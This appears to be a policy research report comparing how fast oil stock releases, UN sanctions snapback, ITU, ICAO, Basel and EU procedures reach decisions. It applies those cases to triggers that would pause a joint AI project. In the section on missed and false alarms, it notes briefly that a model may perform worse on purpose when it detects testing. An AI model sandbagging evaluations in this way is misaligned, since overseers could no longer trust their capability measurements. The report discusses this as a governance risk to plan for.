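| Hurricane Katrina | 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 | 60 |
| War in Libya | 17 February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | 126 | 60 |
| Invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 | 62.7 |
| Invasion of Ukraine, second release | 24 February 2022 | 1 April 2022 | 36 | 120 |
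| War on Iran | 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 | 400 |

The 2026 release was more than twice as large as both 2022 releases combined. Iran's response to the war had almost stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Axios' *International agency announces historic oil release amid Iran war* (2026). Germany and Austria announced contributions the same day, and Japan promised to start the following Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 15 March members had committed 412 million barrels, though some would not be available until the end of the month.

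Members can act this quickly because the oil is already in storage. They must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, so in a crisis they only have to agree on how much to release. Money appropriated in advance would give an AI project a similar head start.

But permission to act does not guarantee speed. In 2011 members had the same stocks and procedure, yet they took four months to act. They waited to see whether other producers would replace the lost Libyan oil, and acted only after OPEC, the oil exporters' group, failed to agree to increase production. A permissive trigger works best when the right response depends on circumstances and members broadly agree on the aim. An AI project could use one to rent extra chips after a data centre fails. But such a trigger is a poor way to stop a dangerous training run if those with the power to use it would rather wait.

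### UN sanctions on Iran

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia could therefore normally block new sanctions on Iran, its ally. When the council lifted its sanctions under the nuclear deal of 2015, the United States and its European partners wanted a way to restore them that Russia could not veto. Resolution 2231 provided one, known as snapback. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps:

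1. A participant in the deal that sees "significant non-performance" takes the matter to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day clock starts.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to continue sanctions relief within ten days, the council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
4. If the council has not adopted such a resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return.

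Because the vote is on continuing the relief, the sanctions return if it is vetoed or if fewer than nine members support it. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in 2025, citing Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, which was more than 40 times the agreed limit.

| Date (2025) | Step | Days since notification |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | The three countries notify the council | 0 |
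| 8 September | South Korea, as president, proposes continuing the relief | 11 |
| 19 September | The proposal fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions | 22 |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also fails | 29 |
| 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York | Six earlier resolutions apply again | 30 |

The delay before sanctions returned left time to bargain. The three countries offered to extend sanctions relief if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed to new inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but these had no deadlines and the Europeans considered them inadequate. After the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

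Iran, Russia and China disputed the procedure's validity. Iran argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and so no longer counted as participants. Russia objected that they had skipped the joint commission. The Europeans had started that stage in January 2020 but suspended it, and the resolution left room to argue over whether this was enough. The United States had faced a similar objection in August 2020, when most of the council dismissed its attempt to restore sanctions because it had left the deal two years earlier.

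The UN nevertheless treated the sanctions as back in force, according to AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). In October Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. The procedure could restore sanctions over Russia's objection but not make Russia enforce them. Even before the vote, analysts expected Russia and China to obstruct the committee and expert panel that supervise the sanctions.

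A joint AI project would have less trouble with enforcement because it controls its own computers. Its founders could decide that training will stop at a certain level of capability unless the council votes to continue. If the council were divided or slow to meet, training would stay stopped. The Iranian case suggests that the founders should settle who may start the countdown and who judges whether the condition holds, since Iran and Russia attacked both points. They should also consider requiring two members, or one member and the safety officer, to start the countdown, so that no single government can halt the project as a bargaining tactic.

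### Compute thresholds

An AI trigger needs a measurable condition. The computing power used for training is the most convenient, because a developer can estimate it before a run begins. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

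Fifteen months after California passed the law, this threshold misses some leading models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, used less than 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 used five times the threshold in 2025, so the threshold covers that older model but not some that advanced the frontier a year later. Anthropic's largest models may still exceed it, as a commenter noted in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under SB 53, but its smaller models would not need the report.

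The disclosure is more serious for international agreements. Many proposals rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which are hard to hide. backslashN worries that if 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, clusters too small to attract monitoring may soon be able to train dangerous ones. A joint AI project can measure its own computing use, but it would have the same difficulty if it relied on a computing threshold to tell when a competitor had caught up.

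A lower threshold would catch more models, but also more developers who pose little risk. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller companies, and estimated that leading models use about 100 times that much compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later implies that many Claude models use less than ten times the proposed cutoff.

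Any fixed number will age as training methods improve. Suppose that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

To keep catching the same capability, the threshold would have to fall ninefold in those two years.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to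 solve problems and write code.

A limit on loss alone would miss some differences in capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Such a limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

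Loss can also overstate gains in capability. METR estimates that loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–25, while capability scores have not sped up as much. A project that used loss as its trigger might have paused several times this year for drops in loss that barely improved what the models could do.

### Capability thresholds

Measuring what a model can do avoids some of these problems but requires more judgement. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company meets if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that AI, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that further acceleration must seem likely. The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" such a pace.

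On 9 November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall direction.

Acting on a forecast makes sense because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed such an acceleration in the past only after it occurred. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, when it expected them or how much they would speed up its research.

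Even observed progress was open to dispute. Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration at less than twofold, but METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought the company might already have crossed the twofold threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so neither could establish whether the company had crossed the threshold.

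Meeting the threshold also did not trigger a complete set of actions. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The policy also includes stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not promise to follow alone. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

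### Missed alarms and false alarms

A trigger based on an uncertain measurement will sometimes fail to go off when it should and sometimes go off for nothing. Suppose a project agrees to pause when a model scores 160 on an index like Epoch AI's, where the 90% confidence interval around a top score is about five points wide. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 1.5 points:

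5 ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.5

| True level of the model | Chance of a pause if the trigger is 160 | Chance of a pause if the trigger is 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 161 (dangerous) | 75% | 98% |
| 158 (harmless) | 9% | 50% |

Lowering the trigger by two points almost eliminates the chance of a missed alarm but makes a false alarm more than five times as likely, and no trigger level removes both risks. Because a short halt costs little, a project could use a low trigger for halts, accept several false alarms a year, and keep a higher trigger for expensive steps such as cancelling a model.

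This calculation assumes that nobody is trying to influence the score. A developer can keep a run just under a compute limit, or avoid the tests most likely to reveal a problem. A director whose budget depends on progress is similarly tempted. A model may also perform worse on purpose if it detects that it is being tested.

### Independent assessors and review clauses

An independent assessor can catch much of this if it sees the same evidence as the developer. For the pandemic bonds, AIR Worldwide applied a fixed formula to WHO's data, so neither investors nor recipients could easily dispute the result. Assessing an AI model leaves more to interpretation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

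A joint project's council should receive the assessor's report without the kind of redactions METR had to accept at Anthropic, even if the public version leaves out commercial or security secrets.

Assessment also takes time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which is longer than a two-month training run. An assessor who arrives when a trigger is met will often be too late to help decide whether to continue. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. A joint project could have evaluators in place from its first day.

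Evaluators cannot fix an outdated threshold unless somebody has the power to change it. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department says it must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour thresholds based on computing power, even though capability is more closely tied to the danger. The department can only recommend changes, so the existing threshold stays in force until the legislature acts.

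If the computing power needed for a capability falls threefold each year, a threshold is three times too high by the first annual review, and nine times too high if legislators then take another year to change it. A joint AI project could avoid this by applying a reversed default to the threshold. The founding agreement could lower the threshold by a set factor every six months unless the council voted to keep it. Delay would then make the trigger more sensitive, and members who thought it too strict would have to win the vote.

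## Technical rules in telecommunications, aviation and banking

A formula can lower a threshold every six months because a threshold is a single number. Instructions for testing a model or guarding its parameters run to many pages, and experts have to rewrite them as the technology changes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, can approve a technical standard of this kind in five weeks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, usually takes about two years, though in 2016 it banned one type of cargo with 39 days' notice. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on rules for banks, took 18 months to turn its first draft on cryptoassets into a standard, and began reviewing that standard before it took effect.

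### ITU's fast track

ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations, cover matters such as how telephone networks connect and how software compresses video. They are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law. Until 1988 ITU approved them only at the end of each four-year study period, according to Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*. Procedural changes then cut the typical approval time to two years, then to 18 months, and to nine months by the late 1990s.

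In October 2000 members adopted a fast track, officially the Alternative Approval Process. A working document from ITU (2023) sets out its stages:

1. Consent: a study group, which brings together experts from governments and companies, agrees that a draft is mature.
2. Last call: members have four weeks to comment. If they point out nothing worse than typing errors, the draft becomes a standard.
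3. Comment resolution: experts deal with any comments by correspondence or at meetings, and revise the text.
4. Additional review: members have three weeks to comment on the revision, and silence again means approval.
5. Meeting: if comments remain, the study group decides. Its members try to agree, but the text can pass with one government opposed.

An objection to an ITU draft leads to another stage, whereas in a council's silence procedure it would stop the proposal. ITU opens last calls only on the 1st and 16th of each month. Waiting for the next date adds about a week on average, so an undisputed draft usually needs five weeks. A disputed draft needs nine or ten weeks if experts settle the comments within two. These figures are consistent with the two-month average that ITU reports.

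ITU also estimates that the fast track cut approval time by 80 to 90%. Lightwave reports that approval took nine months in the years just before, which would make the saving 78%. Both percentages exclude drafting, which comes before consent and can take much longer than approval.

The first two standards approved under the fast-track procedure passed in March 2001, about five months after ITU members adopted it. One of them, which Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* identifies as G.964, specifies how a local telephone exchange connects to the network that reaches its customers. Most drafts seem to meet little resistance. One ITU results notice lists 27 of 29 fast-track texts as approved, though a single batch is weak evidence of the usual rate.

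Setting up the fast track took far longer than using it. Governments first had to amend ITU's Convention, a treaty, which they did at a conference in Minneapolis in 1998. An advisory group then had 18 months to write the detailed procedure, according to ITU. The founders of a joint AI project could avoid this delay by including a fast track in the founding agreement.

### Telephone numbers and radio frequencies

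Under the Convention, texts with policy or regulatory implications cannot use the fast track. They go through the traditional process, which takes about nine months according to The IT Law Wiki. Governments get at least three months to reply to a formal consultation, and 70% of those that reply must support going ahead. The text is then approved only if no government opposes it at the final meeting.

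ITU's list of texts on this track in 2025 included the international telephone numbering plan, a guideline on the misuse of numbers and another on economic policy for connected devices. A numbering plan determines which authority controls a range of numbers and can take them away, so it is not purely technical. Doubtful cases also go through the traditional process, because ITU considers formal consultation of its member states necessary for them. At a study group meeting, a single government can send a text to the traditional process by declaring that it has policy implications. ITU even used the traditional process in January 2024 to approve the latest edition of its fast-track rules, although that edition did not change the fast-track process.

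Radio frequencies have a much slower procedure. The Radio Regulations are a binding treaty, and only a World Radiocommunication Conference, held every three or four years, can revise them. Each conference also recommends the agenda for the next one, so that engineers have time to study whether a new service would interfere with existing ones. With four years between conferences, a matter that arises at a random moment waits two years on average for a place on an agenda and another four for a decision:

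average wait = 4 ÷ 2 + 4 = 6 years

The longest wait is eight years. New rules then need about another year to take effect. For example, those agreed in December 2023 applied from January 2025.

Governments tolerate this because radio signals cross borders, so a country that ignores the rules can disrupt its neighbours' services. Satellites and transmitters also last for many years, and their owners cannot easily move them to another frequency. But members can make room for an urgent matter. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. That autumn, ITU's highest conference added flight tracking to the agenda of the radio conference due in November 2015. The radio conference then reserved a frequency band for satellites to receive aircraft position signals. The process took only 20 months, partly because a radio conference was already approaching.

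### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures. A standard on air navigation normally goes through six stages:

1. Proposal: a government, an industry group or ICAO's own staff identifies a need.
2. Technical review: the Air Navigation Commission, whose members serve as experts and not as national delegates, gives the work to a specialist panel. Outside bodies also nominate experts, including the air traffic controllers' federation that published IFATCA's *Making SARPs*.
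3. Comments: governments and international organisations usually have three months to respond, after which the commission revises the text.
4. Vote: ICAO's Council of 36 states adopts the standard by a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes.
5. Disapproval: the standard takes effect unless a majority of all 193 member states, at least 97, register their disapproval.
6. Differences: a state that does not intend to follow the standard tells ICAO how its own rules will differ.

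ICAO puts the time from proposal to adoption at about two years. Imibo's *ICAO Amendment Process*, an unofficial guide, describes a typical calendar in which the Council adopts a standard in March, the disapproval period ends around July and the standard applies from November. The whole process, from proposal to application, therefore takes about two years and eight months.

Imibo also states that a majority of members has never disapproved an amendment, which is plausible. If each state had the 2% chance of objecting assumed earlier for silence procedures, about four of 193 would object on average, far fewer than the 97 needed for a majority. If a single objection could block the text, it would fail about 98% of the time. ICAO can rely on silence despite its size because a few objectors cannot block an amendment for everyone else, but can file differences and carry on as before.

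### Aircraft tracking and battery cargo

The loss of MH370 also showed that airlines could lose track of a large aircraft over the ocean, and ICAO started work on a tracking standard. The table compares that standard with ICAO's ban on carrying lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft.

| | Aircraft tracking | Battery ban |
|---|---|---|
| Council decision | November 2015 | 22 February 2016 |
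| Rule applies from | 8 November 2018 | 1 April 2016 |
| Time from decision to effect | 3 years | 39 days |
| What airlines had to do | Obtain the position of large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans | Stop loading the batteries |

ICAO held a special meeting within about two months of the accident, and a safety conference backed the 15-minute interval in February 2015. The Council adopted the tracking standard 20 months after the accident, slightly faster than ICAO's usual two years. The standard took effect 56 months after the accident. Almost two-thirds of that time came after the Council's vote, while airlines arranged equipment, contracts and procedures. Some airlines could track their aircraft well before the 2018 deadline.

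A related standard took even longer. In March 2016 the Council required new large aircraft to transmit their position automatically every minute when in distress. ICAO postponed the start date in stages from January 2021 to January 2025, almost 11 years after the accident.

The battery ban was quick mainly because airlines had nothing to install. They only had to refuse a type of cargo that could still travel by ship or on cargo aircraft, and batteries inside laptops and phones were exempt. The legal route was also shorter, because detailed rules on dangerous goods are in technical instructions that the Council can amend without the disapproval period that a new standard requires.

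The whole process took longer than those 39 days. Freighters with lithium batteries among their cargo crashed after fires in 2010 and 2011, and tests later showed that fire suppression systems in cargo holds could not reliably control a battery fire. ICAO's dangerous goods panel still declined to recommend a ban in October 2015. The Air Navigation Commission then supported one, and the Council agreed. Expert committees can therefore slow a decision as well as speed it up, and in this case members needed a way to overrule the panel.

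Some countries wrote the ban into national law later. The United States did so only in March 2019, almost three years after ICAO's start date, although airlines had generally complied from the beginning. The ban was supposed to be temporary, and ICAO expected a standard for fire-resistant packaging by 2018, but the ban still applied in 2025. A ban adopted quickly can last for years if lifting it depends on a technical solution that nobody has found.

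According to a working paper for the ICAO Assembly (ICAO, 2022), passengers, industry and governments still expect the organisation to move quickly on safety risks and new technology, but some of the resulting standards are complex to put into practice.

### The Basel Committee's cryptoasset standard

Banks must fund part of their business with their owners' money, called capital, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. The Basel Committee agrees on the minimum. *Just get it done* (Esho, 2025) explains that the Committee's standard divides cryptoassets into two groups. Group 1 contains digital versions of traditional assets, and stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a constant value, usually one dollar) that meet strict conditions. Banks treat these much like ordinary assets.

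Group 2 contains everything else, including bitcoin. Unless an asset in this group meets extra conditions for hedging, it has a risk weight of 1,250%. With Basel's basic capital requirement of 8%, a bank that holds $1 million of such an asset needs:

$1 million × 12.5 × 0.08 = $1 million

A bank must therefore hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of the asset. Esho, who was the committee's secretary general, acknowledged in December 2025 that no stablecoin then on the market qualified for Group 1.

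| Date | Step | Months since the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2021 | The committee publishes a first draft for consultation | 0 |
| 30 June 2022 | It publishes a second draft | 13 |
| 16 December 2022 | It publishes the standard, to start on 1 January 2025 | 18 |
| 13 May 2024 | Its oversight body postpones the start by a year | 35 |
| 17 July 2024 | The committee publishes amendments | 37 |
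| 19 November 2025 | It announces an expedited review | 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | The standard's official start date | 55 |
| 3 December 2026 | It promises an update on the review in early 2027 | 66 |

The Basel Committee had also published a discussion paper in December 2019, and counting from then would add a year and a half to every figure. Regulators still agreed on the text fairly quickly, given that the subject was new and they disagreed about it, and parts of it went faster. *Disclosure of cryptoasset exposures* records that in October 2023 the committee proposed common templates for reporting cryptoasset holdings. It finished them nine months later.

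The market then changed faster than the rules. Erik Thedéen, who chairs the committee, said in October 2025 that stablecoins were "not the focal point" when it wrote the standard, according to Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Boom Might Spur Review of Rules, Basel Chair Says* (2025). By then the United States had passed a law to regulate stablecoins and was leading the push for looser rules, according to PYMNTS's *US Seeks Review of Basel Committee Rules on Banks’ Crypto Holdings*. Financial trade associations had also asked the committee in August 2025 to pause and redesign the standard, arguing in ISDA's *Joint trades submit letter to BCBS calling for recalibration* (2025) that the capital requirements were far higher than the risks justified.

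The Basel Committee (2025) agreed in November 2025 to "expedite" a review of parts of the standard. In February and May 2026 it promised an update later that year. On 3 December it moved the update to the first quarter of 2027, without specifying the elements under review or deciding on any change, according to FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026). The expedited review has now lasted more than a year. Part of the reason, according to Esho, is that members still disagree about the risks of stablecoins, their likely uses and their effects on banks.

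### From agreement in Basel to national law

The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, so banks must follow the standard only where national authorities adopt it. In a 2025 survey reported in Central Banking's *Supervisors report low adoption of newer global standards*, five of 26 supervisory institutions (19.2%) had adopted it in full. The committee counted two member jurisdictions that had adopted it in the year to September 2025.

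Large members have also backed away from the Basel standard on cryptoassets. In August 2024 the British regulator was still committed to it, according to Skadden's *Bank Capital Standards for Cryptoasset Exposures Under the Basel Framework* (2024). By November 2025 the Bank of England had signalled that it would not apply the standard in its current form, and the EU had left out key provisions, according to Newsio's *US and UK revolt forces Basel to rethink brutal crypto capital rules* (2025). The official start date of January 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what banks in those places have to do.

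The same gap exists for other banking rules. The committee completed most of Basel III, its main set of reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, in 2017. By September 2025 only about a third of jurisdictions had fully implemented all of the reforms, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. Esho points out that the core rules on credit and operational risk were in force in more than 80% of jurisdictions. Members review one another's laws and publish the deviations they find, so investors at least know which countries have departed from the agreement.

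### What makes a procedure fast

| Procedure | How governments consent | How a government can avoid the rule | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU fast track | Silence, or at most one opposed at a meeting | Ignore it | 2 months from finished draft to approval |
| ITU traditional process | Consultation, then a meeting with none opposed | Ignore it | 9 months from finished draft to approval |
| Radio conference | Agreement at a conference | Enter a formal reservation | 4–8 years from a new matter to a decision |
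| ICAO standard | Two-thirds of the Council, then silence | File a difference | 2 years from proposal to adoption |
| Basel standard | Consensus | Decline to adopt it | 18 months from first draft to agreement (cryptoassets) |

The times cover different parts of the process, so they are only roughly comparable. Comparing procedures within one organisation is more informative. ITU's two tracks use the same study groups and differ mainly in subject matter and in whether governments are formally consulted. ITU can skip that consultation when the content is narrow, because a ministry has little reason to study a specification that does not affect its policies.

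Expert committees help because they settle most disagreements before the formal procedure begins. Their members already know the subject and can work between meetings. Tacit consent helps most in large organisations, where collecting explicit approval from every government could take years. It is safe for governments as long as they have a way to act on serious objections, such as a further review at ITU or a filed difference at ICAO.

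None of this shortens the time people need to comply. Airlines could stop loading batteries in weeks but needed years to meet the tracking standard, even though the Council adopted both rules within about three months of each other. Similarly, an AI project would comply faster with a rule that forbids a risky configuration than with one that requires a new secure building.

### Was speed bought with weak obligation?

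A sceptic could argue that these bodies move quickly only because their rules are not binding. ITU's Recommendations are voluntary, ICAO lets states file differences from its standards, and the Basel Committee has no legal power. The Radio Regulations, the most binding rules of the four, take the longest to change. Governments also insisted on keeping regulatory matters off ITU's fast track, which suggests they would not have accepted approval by silence for rules that constrain them.

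However, weak obligation is not enough to make a body fast. Basel's rules have no legal force, yet the cryptoasset review has been slow because regulators know that markets and other countries will press them to comply. ITU's fast and traditional tracks produce standards with the same status, so obligation cannot explain why the fast track takes two months and the traditional track nine. The battery ban took effect in 39 days even though it strictly prohibited something airlines had been doing.

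A rule's formal status is also a poor guide to how binding it is in practice. A manufacturer that ignores an ITU standard may end up with equipment that doesn't work with anyone else's. A state that falls below ICAO's minimum standards risks having other countries refuse its aircraft or its pilots' licences, and over the high seas ICAO's rules of the air allow no differences. The opt-outs still matter because they let a government with an unusual problem decline a rule without blocking it for others. They probably do more to explain why governments agreed to the procedures than how quickly any particular decision was made.

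It could be easier for a joint AI project than for these bodies to set binding technical rules quickly, because most of the rules would apply to its own staff, contractors and data centres. The project could make those rules binding through employment terms and contracts, without needing 27 or 193 national laws. It would need national implementation, the slowest part of the Basel process, only for rules that members had to enforce at home, such as background checks by their intelligence services or limits on exporting chips.

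### Which rules an AI project could update this way

Reporting formats are the easiest case. If every data centre sent the council a monthly form on computing use, failed safety tests and security incidents, a technical committee could change the form through a procedure like ITU's, with a four-week last call. Sites could use the new version the following month. The committee would need to keep some fields constant so that the council could compare years. The council should still decide who may see the reports, since members might disagree for commercial or military reasons.

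Test methods need frequent updates, because models improve and may learn to recognise old tests. ITU's guideline would be too rigid for this, because it discourages changing a new standard for at least two years except to add to it or correct a significant error. If Epoch AI's trend continued, the frontier would rise 28 points in that time, or between five and six model generations. A project could instead let its committee revise the tests whenever a new generation appears.

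A technical change to a test could alter a political decision. In the earlier example of a pause at 160 points, a revised test that raised every score by two points would increase the harmless model's chance of causing a false alarm from 9% to 50%, although nobody had voted for a stricter trigger. A test that lowered scores would be worse, because dangerous models could pass. The committee should therefore run the old and new tests on the same models and adjust the scale before it switches. If there is still a real difference in which models would trigger a pause, the council should decide.

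ITU lets one government move a text to the slower track. This safeguard would protect members against such hidden policy changes, but it would also let any member easily delay a test it disliked. A compromise would be to use the new test alongside the old one while the council considers the objection, so that evidence collection continues.

Security standards require more speed and allow fewer exceptions. Even 39 days is too long to leave a flaw open that lets intruders copy a model's parameters, so security staff need authority to fix it right away and write the permanent rule afterwards. The committee could let restrictions take effect immediately but require a full review before anyone relaxes them. The battery ban is a warning that such restrictions can outlive their purpose, so each emergency rule should have a date by which the committee must renew or replace it.

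Opt-outs would be dangerous at any site that stores the model's parameters. If five data centres each hold a full copy, an intruder only needs to break into the least secure one. A member that could not meet a new standard should be able to say so, as it can at ICAO. Its data centre would then have to give up its copy until it complied, but the member could continue with work that does not need the full model.

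The experts may be the hardest part to reproduce. Many people who understand frontier models work, or hope to work, for the private companies that a joint AI project would compete with. ITU accepts company experts because most of them want equipment that works together. In AI safety testing, a company might gain from a method that its own models pass easily. The project would need enough of its own staff to check what outside experts propose.

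## What political science has measured about decision speed

The same organisation can make one rule quickly and another slowly, as ICAO did with batteries and aircraft tracking. A few cases cannot show how much of the difference is due to the procedure and how much to the subject. Political scientists have tried to separate the two for EU law, where archives give dates for thousands of proposals. Most find that majority voting speeds up decisions and that a stronger European Parliament slows them down. They disagree about the size of these effects and about whether a council becomes slower when it gains members.

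### Measuring how long a decision takes

Most of these studies count the days from the European Commission's formal proposal to its adoption by the Council of the EU. This count includes waiting and deliberation, but not the time before anyone drafts a proposal or the time it takes to carry out the law.

Political scientists usually measure decision speed with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, meaning the chance that a pending proposal will pass in the next short period, and it can include proposals that have not passed yet.

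Suppose that each week governments adopt 10% of the proposals still pending under unanimity and 15% of those under majority voting. The hazard ratio is:

15% ÷ 10% = 1.5

Half of the proposals would pass within 6.6 weeks under unanimity and within 4.3 weeks under majority voting. A 50% higher hazard therefore shortens the typical wait by about a third.

Leaving out unfinished proposals can make a council look much faster than it is. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, examined 5,183 proposals from 1984–94, 28% of which were still undecided at the end of 1995. The median time to a decision was 156 days overall, but 392 days for proposals made in 1993. König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, covered 9,131 proposals from 1984–99 and gave a median of about 140 days for the early 1990s. The 140-day figure is lower most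 likely because it counts only adopted proposals.

A median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Of the proposals that Schulz and König recorded as decided, one in seven had taken a year or more. A proposal on exemptions from value-added tax took 3,626 days, almost ten years.

### The main EU studies

Three other studies cover different periods or types of law. *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) analysed directives, which set a goal that each country must write into its own law. *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (Golub, 2007) applied a different model to a larger set of directives. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) went back to the 1970s and included regulations, which apply directly in every country, and decisions, which bind only those they address.

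| Study | Proposals | Model | Effect of majority voting | Effect of Parliament's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub (1999) | 1,141 directives, 1974–95 | Log-logistic | 74% less time in 1974–79 | 147% or 174% more time, depending on the procedure |
| Schulz and König | 5,183 of all three types, 1984–94 | Log-logistic | 79% less time | 286% more time |
| König (2007) | 9,131 of all three types, 1984–99 | Log-logistic | Faster | Modestly slower |
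| Golub (2007) | 1,669 directives, 1968–98 | Cox | Faster | Slower |
| Golub and Ovádek | 1,616 of all three types, 1973–76 | Cox | Hazard 30% higher after three weeks, 125% higher after a year | Slower at first, even when Parliament only gives an opinion |

The percentages from the log-logistic models are changes in duration, while those from the Cox models are changes in the hazard, so readers cannot compare them directly.

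### Majority voting

Schulz and König explain the effect of majority voting with seven governments whose preferred policies lie at points 1 to 7 on a line. Under unanimity, they cannot change any existing policy between 1 and 7, because every move would make at least one of them worse off. If five votes are enough, only policies between 3 and 5 are stuck. In practice, governments try to bargain their way out of a blockage, for example by offering concessions on another subject. This takes time, and majority voting reduces the number of blockages they have to bargain over.

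Two estimates of how much majority voting sped up directives in the 1970s are similar. Golub's 1999 study found that it cut their duration by 74%. Golub and Ovádek found that, before December 1974, it raised the hazard for directives by about 400%, to five times its level under unanimity. If the hazard stayed constant over time, that would cut duration by about 80%.

For regulations, the same study found only a 43% increase in the hazard, or about 30% less time by the same conversion. Majority voting may help more with laws that are harder to agree on. But Schulz and König estimated a 79% reduction in decision time for a sample in which directives were a small minority, so the type of law cannot fully explain the difference. Most of the evidence fits a reduction between 30% and 80%.

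Governments can get this benefit without holding many votes, because a minister who expects to lose has a reason to compromise early. Golub calls this effect "the shadow of the vote". Historians and political scientists long believed that the threat of being outvoted had disappeared in 1966, when France insisted on unanimity for matters of vital national interest. At a summit in Paris in December 1974, leaders agreed to stop seeking unanimity on every question.

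Golub and Ovádek found that the summit made no measurable difference, because majority voting was already speeding up decisions. Officials at the time believed otherwise. In 1975 a senior Commission official credited the new agreement with pushing Ireland towards a compromise on fish tariffs. But the archives show that governments adopted the measure under a treaty article that normally required unanimity, and that Ireland won higher tariffs on mackerel and herring.

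This suggests that the founders of a joint AI project should write majority voting into its founding agreement. A later promise to insist less on unanimity may change little.

It is less clear whether majority voting helps with the most difficult proposals. Golub and Ovádek found that its advantage grows the longer a proposal has been pending. Schulz and König found that it raised the chance of adoption only during the first 300 days, after which the two voting rules looked about the same. This comparison did not adjust for differences in subject or type of law, and the two studies use data from different decades, so neither result settles the question.

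### Parliament and early agreements

Until 1987 the European Parliament could only give opinions on proposed laws. The Single European Act introduced the cooperation procedure, which gave it a second reading and more influence over amendments. The Maastricht Treaty of 1993 added codecision, which allowed a third reading and let Parliament reject a law. Golub's 1999 study estimated that cooperation lengthened the legislative process by 147% and codecision by 174%.

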